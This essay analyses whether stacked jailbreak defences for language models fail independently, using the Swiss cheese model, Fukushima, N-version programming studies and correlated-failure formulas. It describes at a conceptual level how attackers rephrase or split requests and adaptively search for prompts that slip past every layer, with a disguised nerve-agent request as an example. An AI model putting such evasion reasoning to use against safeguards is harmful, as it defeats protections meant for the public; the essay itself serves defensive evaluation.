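# Do layered jailbreak defences multiply protection? The Swiss cheese model and correlated failure

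## Jailbreaks, defence layers and the claim that layers multiply

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to give help that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to bypassing the security restrictions on Apple's iPhone so that owners could install third-party software. A language model's restrictions are less rigid than a phone's because they consist mostly of trained behaviour and statistical filters, and people keep finding ways round them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, notes that users can sometimes get harmful output just by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

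No single defence has stopped every jailbreak, so developers use several at once, an approach engineers call defence in depth. The usual illustration is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each defence is a slice with holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. If each layer misses a small share of attacks and the layers fail independently, the shares multiply, so a few mediocre layers together give strong protection. How much protection layering gives therefore depends heavily on whether jailbreak defences fail independently.

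### Terms

The target model is the language model that the defences protect. Researchers measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which it gets a harmful answer from the target model.

That number depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they have ten attempts. (The tests used prompt injection, which is closely related to jailbreaking, and the figures came from the developers of models released between April 2024 and July 2025.) If the ten attempts were independent, that would mean a success rate of about 7% per attempt, so either figure could be reported for the same model.

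A false refusal happens when a system refuses a harmless request, for example because a filter mistakes a nurse's question about lethal doses for a poisoner's. The attack success rate is worthless without the false refusal rate, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Every layer that can block an attack can also block harmless requests, so false refusals increase as developers add layers. If two layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, and never the same ones, together they block 2%.

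An adaptive attacker adjusts the attack to the defence in place, changing each failed prompt and trying again until something works or the budget runs out. Many tests instead run a fixed list of known jailbreaks against a defence and count how many get through, so a defence can do very well on these tests and still do badly against an adaptive attacker.

The defences themselves fall into three groups, which Chen and colleagues name after the place where they act:

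- The perception layer inspects or alters the input before the model answers. An example is a guard model, a separate and usually smaller model that classifies each prompt as harmful or harmless.
- The generation layer steers the model's choice of words or reviews the finished answer. An example is a second guard model that classifies the answer before the user sees it.
- The parameter layer consists of defences trained into the target model's own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An example is preference alignment, in which ratings of sample answers train the model to decline harmful requests.

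### One request through the stack

Suppose a user wants instructions for making a nerve agent and presents the request as research for a novel. At the perception layer, a guard model first scores the prompt for harmfulness. If the score is above a threshold set by the developer, the exchange ends before the prompt reaches the target model.

Suppose the fictional setting lowers the score and the prompt passes. The next defence is the parameter layer. The target model was trained on many requests of this kind, some of them disguised, so it may well refuse.

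If the target model starts to comply, the remaining defence is the generation layer, where a guard model classifies the answer. The answer contains chemistry no matter what the prompt looked like. In October 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a version of this check that updates its score while the target model is still producing text.

Any one of these layers can stop the attack, so the user gets the instructions only if there is a joint failure, meaning that all the layers miss the same attack.

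Some of the defences that developers call layers work differently. Anthropic's 2024 plan, which it labelled non-binding, had four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers on prompts and answers, slower monitoring of answers after the fact, and a procedure for detecting new jailbreaks and patching against them. Only the classifiers can block an answer before it reaches an ordinary user. Access controls determine which safeguards apply to which users, and monitoring and patching help to catch later attempts. These may be worth a lot, particularly against someone who needs many tries, but multiplying the miss rates of all four layers would be a mistake.

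### The multiplication claim

If two layers each miss 10% of 1,000 jailbreak attempts, the first lets 100 through. If the second also misses 10% of those 100, 10 attempts (1% of the total) get past both. A third layer that missed 10% of those 10 would reduce the share to 0.1%.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a paper on AI safety techniques in general, starts with one technique that has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and reaches 1 in 10 billion by stacking techniques, which is the figure for five of them. This calculation requires each technique to be sufficient on its own to keep the system safe, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail at once. It also requires the failures to be independent. The paper assumes independence, but its subtitle, *Independent Safety Mechanisms or Shared Failures?*, presents this as an open question.

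Independence means that one layer's failure gives no information about whether another will fail. In the example, independence justifies applying the second layer's 10% miss rate to the 100 attempts that reach it. But those attempts have already got past one defence, and whatever made them hard for the first layer to catch, such as an unusual language or a convincing pretext, may make them hard for the second as well. If both layers miss exactly the same attempts, all 100 get through, the stack misses 10%, and the second layer adds only false refusals. The combined miss rate could also fall below 1% if the second layer is especially good at catching what the first misses. Nobody can tell which is the case from the two layers' separate scores.

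*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same product of miss rates and notes that it needs correcting where independence fails. It also states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." The second half of that claim is too strong, since researchers have measured a fair number of layers and some combinations, but it is a fairly accurate description of the official recommendations.

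### Who recommends layers, and on what grounds

The vocabulary came to AI from older safety fields. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) made an early case for defence in depth in advanced AI in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*. They took their definition from the US nuclear regulator, which calls for "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense". Designers of a nuclear plant have to create that independence. Ee and colleagues used the word in the same sense when they recommended that AI developers put "multiple independent measures" in place for the most important kinds of safety work. Their recommendation to build independent layers is not evidence that existing layers are independent.

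The opening example from Ee and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, and the fourth prevented a detonation. Ee and colleagues conclude that one layer, or even a handful, is too few for a technology with such stakes. That is fair, but a single accident defeated three mechanisms together, and anyone who had multiplied four separate failure rates beforehand would have badly underestimated the chance of coming that close to a detonation.

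The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) recommended "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence" and linked the idea to the Swiss cheese model by name. As evidence, it cited infection control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together cut the risk of disease substantially. The comparison shows that layering can work, but not that it works for jailbreaks, because a vaccine and a mask act by unrelated mechanisms and it is unclear whether a guard model and a refusal-trained target model do.

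By the November 2025 update, the slices had become stages in a model's life: training, deployment safeguards such as classifiers, monitoring after release, and finally the resilience of society. Bengio and colleagues wrote cautiously in the text that if one safeguard fails, the others "may still succeed". In the caption to their Swiss cheese diagram, they made a bolder claim, that although current techniques are all flawed, layering them "can offer much stronger protection against risks".

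The newest edition, from February 2026, keeps that sentence almost word for word, and Bengio and colleagues again define defence in depth through "independent" layers. They also repeat the infection comparison. In this passage they neither argue that AI safeguards are independent nor measure whether they are. Their definition assumes independence, and the benefit follows from that assumption.

The 2026 edition also uses one heading for two different kinds of defence. In the first, the layers are technical, organisational and societal, and include controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack. A jailbreak prompt doesn't affect a chemical supplier's customer checks, so the assumption is quite plausible for layers this different. The example of the second is a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors, which all process the same conversation, often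 with similar technology. Confidence in the first kind doesn't automatically carry over to the second, which is the one that has to stop a jailbreak. Bengio and colleagues do list as a main challenge the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses, and they add that developers vary widely in how much they disclose.

Developers' own documents are, if anything, worded more cautiously. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective since July) is the company's current framework for managing catastrophic risks. It lists five measures against the misuse of Anthropic's models for known types of chemical and biological weapons: classifier guards, access controls for trusted users exempt from those guards, red-teaming (testers attack the system for the developer), bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find flaws) and threat intelligence. Anthropic expects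 these to be enough, but writes that "we cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

The policy entry gives no miss rate for any of the measures, separately or together. Anthropic recommends that all developers in the industry, at this level of risk, make a strong case that their measures are hard to circumvent reliably and sustainably by jailbreaking. A developer could meet that standard by testing all the layers together as deployed, without assuming that they are independent. The 2024 plan was closer to the Swiss cheese model, with each layer meant to catch misuse that earlier layers had missed. In that plan, Anthropic neither argued that the layers were independent nor measured whether they were. It did plan to update the real-time classifiers regularly with data from the monitoring system, the bug bounty and red-teaming, which should improve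 the classifiers but may also make the layers more alike.

In April 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced a revision to its risk policy in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It promised reports on how it designs safeguards and verifies that they work, "consistent with our principle of defense in depth". Eight months later, it explained in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that no single category of safeguards, such as restricting knowledge or vetting users, would be enough on its own. That is a good argument for having more than one layer, but it doesn't show how much protection the second layer adds.

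In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was redrafting the framework after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for cyber capability. Constantin put the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, so layers cost money as well as causing false refusals. OpenAI has so far kept the principle of defence in depth. The main heading of its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, is "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle", which covers sandboxing during research, close monitoring during internal use and protection against misuse after release.

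### What a test would have to measure

None of these recommendations includes a figure for how often two layers miss the same attack. Researchers could measure this by testing every layer on the same set of attacks and recording each result. Ordinary usage logs aren't enough, because a request that the first layer blocks never reaches the second, so there is no record of whether the second would have caught it.

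That record can be used to measure how far the joint failure rate of a real stack exceeds the product of the separate rates, and whether adding a layer still helps. If a test finds that the two layers that each miss 10% together miss 4%, the joint failure rate is four times the 1% predicted by multiplication, and a safety argument built on 1% is wrong. The second layer has still stopped 60% of the attacks that got past the first, and a developer might gladly accept more compute and false refusals for that. Both results can change with the attacker, because a fixed list of attacks contains joint failures only by chance, while an adaptive attacker can search for them.

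## What accident research says about aligned holes

The Swiss cheese model comes from accident investigators, who were studying joint failures decades before anyone built a jailbreak filter. AI developers adopted the model, often along with the assumption that the layers fail independently. Safety researchers disagree about whether that assumption was part of the original model or whether later users added it.

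### From resident pathogens to cheese

James Reason began by studying everyday slips. *Good and bad reasons*, Larouzee and Le Coze's history of the Swiss cheese model, traces his interest in error to an afternoon in the early 1970s when he spooned cat food into a teapot. In the 1980s, investigators studied disasters such as the Bhopal chemical leak, the loss of the Challenger space shuttle and Chernobyl. They found that an operator's mistake explained rather little about any of them, and Reason turned from studying individual minds to studying organisations.

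Reason's first idea came from medicine, which he had studied for two years. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) compared hidden weaknesses in an organisation to "resident pathogens", which a body can carry for years until some outside stress combines with them to cause disease. The more pathogens a system carries, the more likely an accident becomes, and senior people have the most opportunity to create them. A safety team can look for pathogens in advance, but nobody can foresee all the local events that might trigger them. Reason admitted that the metaphor was "far from being a workable theory".

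The layers came from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer who knew defence in depth from reactor design. One evening in 1987, he and Reason sketched the first version of the model on a paper napkin in a pub. Reason later recalled, "John started to draw overlapping planes, and I put in the holes."

In the version that Reason published in 1990, only the last plane stood for defences. The others stood for senior decision makers, line management, working conditions and the work itself. A bad decision at the top changed form as it passed through the planes, so the original diagram showed how failures in different parts of an organisation could be connected.

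Rob Lee, who headed Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation in the early 1990s, suggested the cheese image. Reason was using the name in print by 1998, but the version that most people know comes from *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a three-page article in the *British Medical Journal*. He was writing for doctors, who knew less about accident theory than pilots or nuclear engineers did, and he simplified the drawing to a row of slices with an arrow running through the holes from "hazards" to "losses". He dropped the management planes from earlier versions. The text of the article still explained where holes come from, but readers who saw only the drawing would miss that explanation.

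### Active failures and latent conditions

Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an error or violation by a frontline worker, such as a pilot or a nurse, and it has an immediate effect. His example is Chernobyl, where the operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, managers or procedure writers introduced earlier, and it can go unnoticed for years.

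Latent conditions can provoke active failures, as when understaffing leaves a tired nurse to do the work of two. They can also directly create a lasting hole in a defence, as when an alarm gives so many false warnings that staff ignore it.

In 1990 Reason called these weaknesses latent failures. He later changed the term on Wreathall's advice, because a decision can create a weakness without being an error. A manager who buys the same valve for every pump in a plant may save money and simplify repairs, but one manufacturing defect could then disable all the pumps.

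Reason's evidence for looking beyond the operators came from nuclear power. An industry body had analysed 180 significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. Reason estimated that operators had initiated only about 8% of them, and that most of the rest lay in maintenance or management. These figures support his claim about where causes originate, but they don't show how often one cause disabled several defences, which is needed to judge whether the defences failed independently.

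### The dispute over independence

In *Applying systems thinking to analyze and learn from events* (2010), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, dismissed the Swiss cheese model as a new version of the domino model, a 1930s theory in which an accident is the last in a row of falling dominoes. She also objected that "independence of the barriers is assumed", along with some randomness in whether the holes line up.

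These two criticisms are hard to reconcile. In a row of dominoes, each fall causes the next, so the falls are strongly dependent. A model could hardly treat barriers as both dominoes and independent. But the second criticism could be right even if the first is wrong.

Larouzee and Le Coze quote Leveson's sentence about independence and then answer other parts of her critique. They object that she mistook the operator's unsafe act for the end of the accident sequence, and that the domino and Swiss cheese models have quite different origins. They add that critics attack the simplified drawing of 2000 and neglect Reason's earlier versions, and that people who sell rival accident models to industry have reasons to call the leading one obsolete. These points may be true, but Larouzee and Le Coze never say whether the barriers are supposed to be independent.

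Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, comes closer to an answer in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023). The paper rebuts five claims from a book by Leveson, none of them about independence, but Hopkins mentions the topic in passing. He gives the usual multiplication argument for independent barriers, then concedes in a footnote that real barriers are often not fully independent, "but this is not the fault of the model". He adds that the collapse of one barrier sometimes brings down all the rest, citing his own book on the Gulf of Mexico oil blowout for an example.

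Hopkins also thinks that major accidents are rarely coincidences. They happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not, and an investigator who asks why will find organisational causes, possibly only a few. So he agrees with Leveson about real barriers, but not about whether Reason overlooked the problem.

Reason's own writing mostly supports Hopkins. The 1990 paper traces one set of poor decisions at the top of a company through its departments. They can leave operations understaffed and workers inadequately trained, and lead to shoddy maintenance and the purchase of dangerous equipment. Reason called the general weakness a type and its results tokens, and argued that correcting one type could remove a large class of tokens. This would make little sense if every hole had a separate cause.

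Eight years later, Reason (1998) argued more explicitly in *Achieving a safe culture* that the defences of a complex system are so varied and widely spread that only something equally widespread can weaken them all. He proposed the organisation's safety culture, meaning its shared beliefs and habits about risk: "Only culture can affect all the 'cheese slices' and their associated holes." A poor culture produces more errors and latent conditions, and lets managers leave known weaknesses unrepaired.

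One of Reason's examples is the Royal Navy between the early 1860s and the late 1880s. Britain was not at war with any major power, and a captain's promotion depended largely on how brightly his ship shone. Crews took the armoured watertight doors off their hinges and filed and rubbed them until they gleamed, and the doors soon stopped keeping out water. A ship has many such doors so that a leak in one compartment doesn't sink it. Because the crew had polished all of them, a calculation based on the number of doors would have overstated the ship's protection.

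So one latent condition can open holes in several barriers, as Reason said repeatedly. Leveson's charge is wrong about his account as a whole, but it is partly justified. Reason explained the rarity of disasters by the number of layers and the constant movement of their holes, which sounds a lot like independent chance. He also claimed that only culture can reach every layer, which is too optimistic because it amounts to treating the layers as nearly independent in every other respect.

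The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gives a counterexample in its glossary entry *Swiss Cheese Model*. To avoid operating on the wrong side of a patient, hospitals label X-rays, have the surgeon mark the spot when first meeting the patient, and check the mark and the records again in the operating room. In an emergency, a hurried technician may mislabel the film, the patient may be unconscious when the surgeon arrives, and the staff may rush or skip the final check. The shortage of time weakens all three safeguards at once, even in a hospital with an excellent culture. AHRQ warns that the Swiss cheese drawing may suggest that the holes are independent, and adds that in health care they line up "distressingly commonly".

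### The picture and the multiplication

Reason argued that each defence has weaknesses, but an accident needs a path through all the defences, so such paths are rare. He made this argument qualitatively and gave no failure rates to multiply. He later said that he never meant the model to be scientific in the sense that an experiment could refute it, and that he cared more about its practical use.

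A second layer of defence helps whenever it catches some of what the first one misses, even if the two layers' failures are correlated. But accepting Reason's Swiss cheese model doesn't justify a figure such as the 1 in 10 billion in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, which depends on the layers failing independently.

The problem with such figures predates AI. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) argued that regulators judge all kinds of complex technology by their redundancy, but predict its effects imperfectly because of ambiguities in this way of thinking. Reason called defence in depth "a mixed blessing" because every added layer makes a system harder for its operators to understand, which can let weaknesses build up unseen. Multiplying failure rates leaves out this effect of new layers on old ones.

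People who use the model professionally differ about what the drawing means. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) collected 159 usable questionnaires at a health-care conference in Amsterdam and through websites on health-care quality. The analysis covered the 85 respondents, from 31 countries, who said they knew the model quite well or very well. They saw the 2000 drawing without its labels and ticked every interpretation they thought applied.

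On average, respondents judged 15.3 of 23 statements correctly, compared with the 11.5 expected from random guessing. About 64% recognised a hole as a weakness in the defences, but only 33% said that it could be a latent error and 20% that it could be an unsafe act. Asked how to make care safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice, which is the answer developers rely on when they cite the model to justify stacking defences.

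The sample was small and self-selected, and Perneger wrote the questionnaire for the study without validating it. It didn't ask about independence, so it can't show how many people took the drawing to imply it. Perneger's own summary of the model suggests that reading, since it describes holes that "open and close at random" and harm that follows when they align by chance. But Reason had written, in the article the drawing came from, that mishaps are far from random and tend to fall into recurrent patterns.

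### Fukushima Daiichi

The flooding of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011 was a common cause, a single condition that makes several layers fail together. The International Atomic Energy Agency published a detailed official account, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, in 2015.

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and most of the equipment that removes that heat needs electricity. Fukushima Daiichi drew power from the grid, had emergency diesel generators for each reactor in case the grid failed, and had batteries for instruments and controls. On March 11 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the grid. The three operating reactors shut down automatically and the diesel generators started, so up to this point the layers worked as designed.

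Less than an hour later, a tsunami reached a height of about 14 to 15 metres at the site, where the ground around the first four reactors was only 10 metres above the sea. Water flooded the low floors of the buildings, which held most of the generators, batteries and switchgear (the panels that distribute electricity). It also wrecked the seawater pumps on the shore, which many of the generators needed for cooling. Only one of the running generators, at Unit 6, kept supplying power. Units 1 and 2 also lost their batteries, Unit 3 kept some battery power for a limited time, and the fuel in all three reactors melted.

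The plant had some diversity among its generators, since a few were air-cooled and didn't depend on the seawater pumps. Two of these stood in a separate building and stayed dry, but their switchgear was in the basement and flooded, so they were useless. The air-cooled generator at Unit 6 and its switchgear were on higher ground and survived, and operators used the generator to keep Units 5 and 6 safe.

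The latent condition was the assumption about how high a tsunami could be, which determined how well the designers protected the site against flooding. Every low-lying system depended on that assumption. A second generator in the same basement protects well against a broken fuel pump but almost not at all against a flood. If each generator failed to start once in 100 attempts, multiplication would put the chance of losing a pair at 1 in 10,000, but the chance of losing both to a flood is the chance of a high enough wave.

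Before the accident, the plant's owner, TEPCO, had made trial calculations that gave wave heights similar to those of 2011. According to the IAEA, the company took no interim measures and the regulator didn't press it to act promptly. In 1998, Reason had described this kind of delay as perhaps the most insidious effect of a poor safety culture. The flood and the safety culture were both common causes here, because the wave disabled equipment that the poor safety culture had left exposed to it.

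### Latent conditions in a jailbreak stack

The layers of a jailbreak defence could share weaknesses in the same way. At least three such weaknesses are plausible, but how much they affect real systems is an empirical question.

Two layers can share a weakness because they share training data. A developer may train a guard model and the target model's refusals on much the same collection of harmful requests. If that collection contains hardly any requests in Zulu, for example, both layers may be poor at recognising them.

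Layers can also share a single written definition of harm. Developers usually write a policy that describes what the model should refuse. If the policy overlooks some dangerous kind of request, the people who label examples for the guard model will mark such requests harmless, and those who rate the target model's answers will reward it for helping. Each layer then works as designed, but the request gets through all of them. Checking the layers against the same policy wouldn't reveal the problem.

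The third candidate is the choice of thresholds for the guard models. If a team sets the thresholds for the prompt and answer classifiers so that neither blocks the harmless chemistry questions in one test set, an attack that resembles a chemistry question may pass both. A wider set of test questions might have led to different thresholds.

All three choices are sensible. Reusing data saves money, a single policy keeps the product consistent, and a common test set makes the layers easy to compare. They are what Reason called latent conditions, a term he came to prefer over "latent failures" because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake.

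The closest equivalent of an active failure is a single miss, such as a guard model scoring one disguised request too low. A developer can patch that jailbreak, but Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming even if people swat them one by one, and recommended draining the swamps where they breed. Here that would mean finding out why the layers missed the request and whether they missed it for the same reason. Buying the second guard model from another company won't help much if both companies trained on the same public data, just as air cooling didn't help the generators whose switchgear was in the basement.

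### Where the analogy strains

In Reason's model, the holes keep moving. A gap caused by an active failure may last only minutes, for example until a rested operator takes over from a tired one. By contrast, nearly all the holes in a stack of jailbreak defences are, in Reason's terms, long-lasting. A guard model's weights stay the same until the developer updates them, so a prompt that gets past it today will probably get past it tomorrow. The target model's answers do vary somewhat between attempts, because most systems choose words partly at random, but this gives a persistent attacker more chances.

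Accidents also happen without anyone searching for holes. Perneger describes the model as drawing attention to "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action", which fairly describes the cases it was made for. Reason's classification of unsafe acts included sabotage, but he was mainly concerned with people who wanted the system to work. The Chernobyl operators are a partial exception, since they deliberately disabled one defence after another. They did it to complete a test, not to find the combination that would destroy the reactor, and they were improvising once it became unstable.

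Reason's explanation of why disasters are rare depends on holes lining up only briefly and by accident. A jailbreak attacker looks for aligned holes deliberately, and can keep whatever got past the first layer while varying the rest of the prompt until the second layer fails too. If the holes stay in place while the attacker tests them repeatedly, a path that almost no ordinary request would take may still be easy to find.

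## What probability theory says about layers that fail together

An attacker who searches for aligned holes is the hardest case for a stack of defences. But even in the easier case, where attacks arrive at random from a fixed collection, multiplying the layers' failure rates can give a badly wrong estimate of how often attacks get through every layer.

### The joint failure rate of two layers

Suppose two layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks in the collection. Each layer's results form a list, with a 1 for every attack it misses and a 0 for every attack it stops. The failure correlation, φ (phi), is the ordinary statistical correlation between the two lists. It is 0 if the layers fail independently and 1 if the lists are identical.

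By definition, φ is the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations. For lists of ones and zeros, the covariance is the joint failure rate minus p₁p₂, and the standard deviations are √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)). Rearranging gives:

joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the product from the multiplication claim, and the second corrects it for correlation. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this formula to jailbreak defences and measures φ for them.

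If each layer misses 10% of attacks, the square root is 0.09. A φ of 0.4 then adds 3.6 percentage points to the 1% expected if the layers were independent.

| φ | Joint failure rate if each layer misses 10% | Joint failure rate if each layer misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 0.41% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Correlation raises the joint failure rate by a larger factor when the layers are good than when they are mediocre. At φ = 0.4, the joint failure rate is 4.6 times the product of the individual rates if each layer misses 10%, but 41 times the product if each misses 1%. As the layers improve, the product shrinks with the square of their failure rate, while the amount added by correlation shrinks only about in proportion to that rate. The lower the multiplied figure, the more its accuracy depends on φ being almost exactly zero.

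A correlated second layer still helps if it stops any attacks that the first one misses. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and φ = 0.4, the second stops 54 of every 100 attacks that get past the first. An independent second layer would stop 90.

φ is easy to misread when the layers have different miss rates. If one layer misses 10% of attacks and the other 40%, φ can't exceed about 0.41, even if the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, because the weaker layer also misses attacks that the stronger one stops. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the general maximum as √(p₁(1−p₂)/(p₂(1−p₁))), where p₁ is the smaller miss rate. For this pair, a φ of 0.4 means that the weaker layer stops almost none of the attacks that the stronger one misses. For two layers that each miss 10%, the same φ means that the second stops more than half of the attacks that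 get past the first. Yang therefore reports φ alongside its share of the maximum, and also converts joint miss rates into an equivalent number of independent layers.

The formula is exact only if both layers receive the same input, and Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that an early layer in a deployed stack may alter the prompt before it reaches the next one. The formula also covers only two layers. If three layers each miss half of all attacks and φ = 0 for every pair, the share of attacks that all three miss can be anywhere from 0% to 25%, compared with 12.5% under full independence. Pairwise figures therefore don't determine the combined miss rate, so a developer with three layers has to test all three on the same attacks.

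### Why difficulty alone makes layers fail together

Layers can fail together without sharing any code, data or designer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for N-version programming in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Advocates of this method hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes.

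Eckhardt and Lee imagined a large population of programmers who all write programs to the same specification. They defined the difficulty of each possible input as the proportion of these programs that would fail on it. If 30% of the programs fail on an input, two programs picked at random will both fail on it with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

The joint failure rate over all inputs is therefore the average of the squared difficulty. This equals the square of the average difficulty, which is the rate independence predicts, plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so the two programs fail independently only in that case, however carefully the organisers keep the programmers apart.

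Suppose half of all jailbreak attacks are easy to recognise and half are hard. Each of two layers misses 2% of the easy half and 38% of the hard half, and within each half the layers fail independently. Each layer misses 20% of attacks overall, so multiplying the two overall rates gives a predicted joint failure rate of 4%. The actual rate is 7.2%, the average of 0.04% for easy attacks and 14.44% for hard ones.

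The φ between these two layers is about 0.2, although their only connection is that the same attacks are hard for both. An engineer who measured this correlation might waste a lot of time looking for a shared component.

Adding layers of this kind makes the multiplied estimate less accurate. For five layers, multiplying the individual failure rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.03%, but the true rate is 0.4%, about 12 times as high. After the first layer or two, nearly all the surviving attacks are hard ones, so each new layer stops only 62% of the attacks that reach it, rather than the 80% it would stop across all attacks.

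Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from one population, so that every team finds the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) restates their version for AI systems that write code and others that check it. In the extended model, the variance is replaced by a covariance, which can be negative and measures how far the inputs that are difficult for one component are also difficult for the other.

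If one of the two layers in the example were reversed, so that it missed 38% of the first half and 2% of the second, each layer would still miss 20% overall, but together they would miss only 0.76% of each half. That is about a fifth of the rate independence predicts and about a tenth of the original pair's rate. The two stacks would look identical if each layer were scored separately on its overall miss rate.

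### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how much difficulty varies in practice. Nancy Leveson, who later criticised the Swiss cheese model, and John Knight published the best-known test of independence in 1986. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they had students at two American universities write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

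The 27 students worked separately from one specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated cases. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from a reference program's.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far above the 2.33 that Knight and Leveson required to reject independence at the 99% level.

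Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically sound, but it gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom doesn't explain the pattern.

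The result angered Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students. They complained that the programming process was casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity. They also said that a later UCLA study, with a far longer specification and a more rigorous process, had found hardly any identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had never tested independence. Its organisers had counted identical faults, but a voting system fails when several programs fail on the same input, and quite different faults can cause that. They added that the UCLA specification was long partly because it dictated algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. A NASA group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had since found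 the same dependence in 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's.

The NASA result is the most convincing part of the reply because it tests the critics' claim that a better process would remove the problem. The critics were right that students had written small programs for a single problem, and Knight and Leveson had themselves said that their result might not extend to other programs.

Knight and Leveson's data show that voting reduced failures substantially. Single programs failed on about 7 cases in 10,000 on average, while groups of three failed on about 4 in 100,000, an improvement of roughly 17 times. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about 1 case in a million, so a calculation that assumed independence would have exaggerated the benefit by a factor of nearly 40.

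These figures don't apply directly to jailbreaks, because a group of three programs fails when two are wrong, whereas a jailbreak succeeds only if every layer misses it. The lesson about separate development still applies, and two studies from 2026 suggest that it holds for AI programmers too.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Agents from five systems, running 23 models, wrote programs in three languages from the original specification, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible groups never failed.

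Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who used the same specification, had thought that none of the common faults came from ambiguity. If Ron and colleagues are right about their own programs, the specification caused different programs to fail together, as a shared definition of harm could cause the layers of a jailbreak defence to fail together.

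Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs written by twelve models for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain it would have given if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the versions, the share dropped below 30%. Using different models helped more than changing the programming language or the prompt, but the failures were still far from independent.

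### The beta factor

Engineers who look after pumps and valves seldom know how difficult every situation is for every component, so they usually summarise common causes in a single number, the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen define β in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* as the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. The model treats the remaining failures as independent.

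For two components that each fail with a small probability p, the joint failure rate is roughly ((1−β)p)² + βp. If p is 1% and β is 10%, independent failures contribute about 0.008% and the common cause 0.1%. The total is about 0.11%, or 11 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying the two failure rates. This matches the table's entry for φ = 0.1, because β and φ are nearly equal when both components have the same low failure rate.

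Fleming's model assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a common cause that disables every component at once. If each component fails with probability p, the joint failure rate can't fall below βp, however many components are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the example of ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time, for a joint failure rate of 1 in 10 billion. If β were just 10%, the joint failure rate would be about 1%, and adding ninety more techniques would barely change it.

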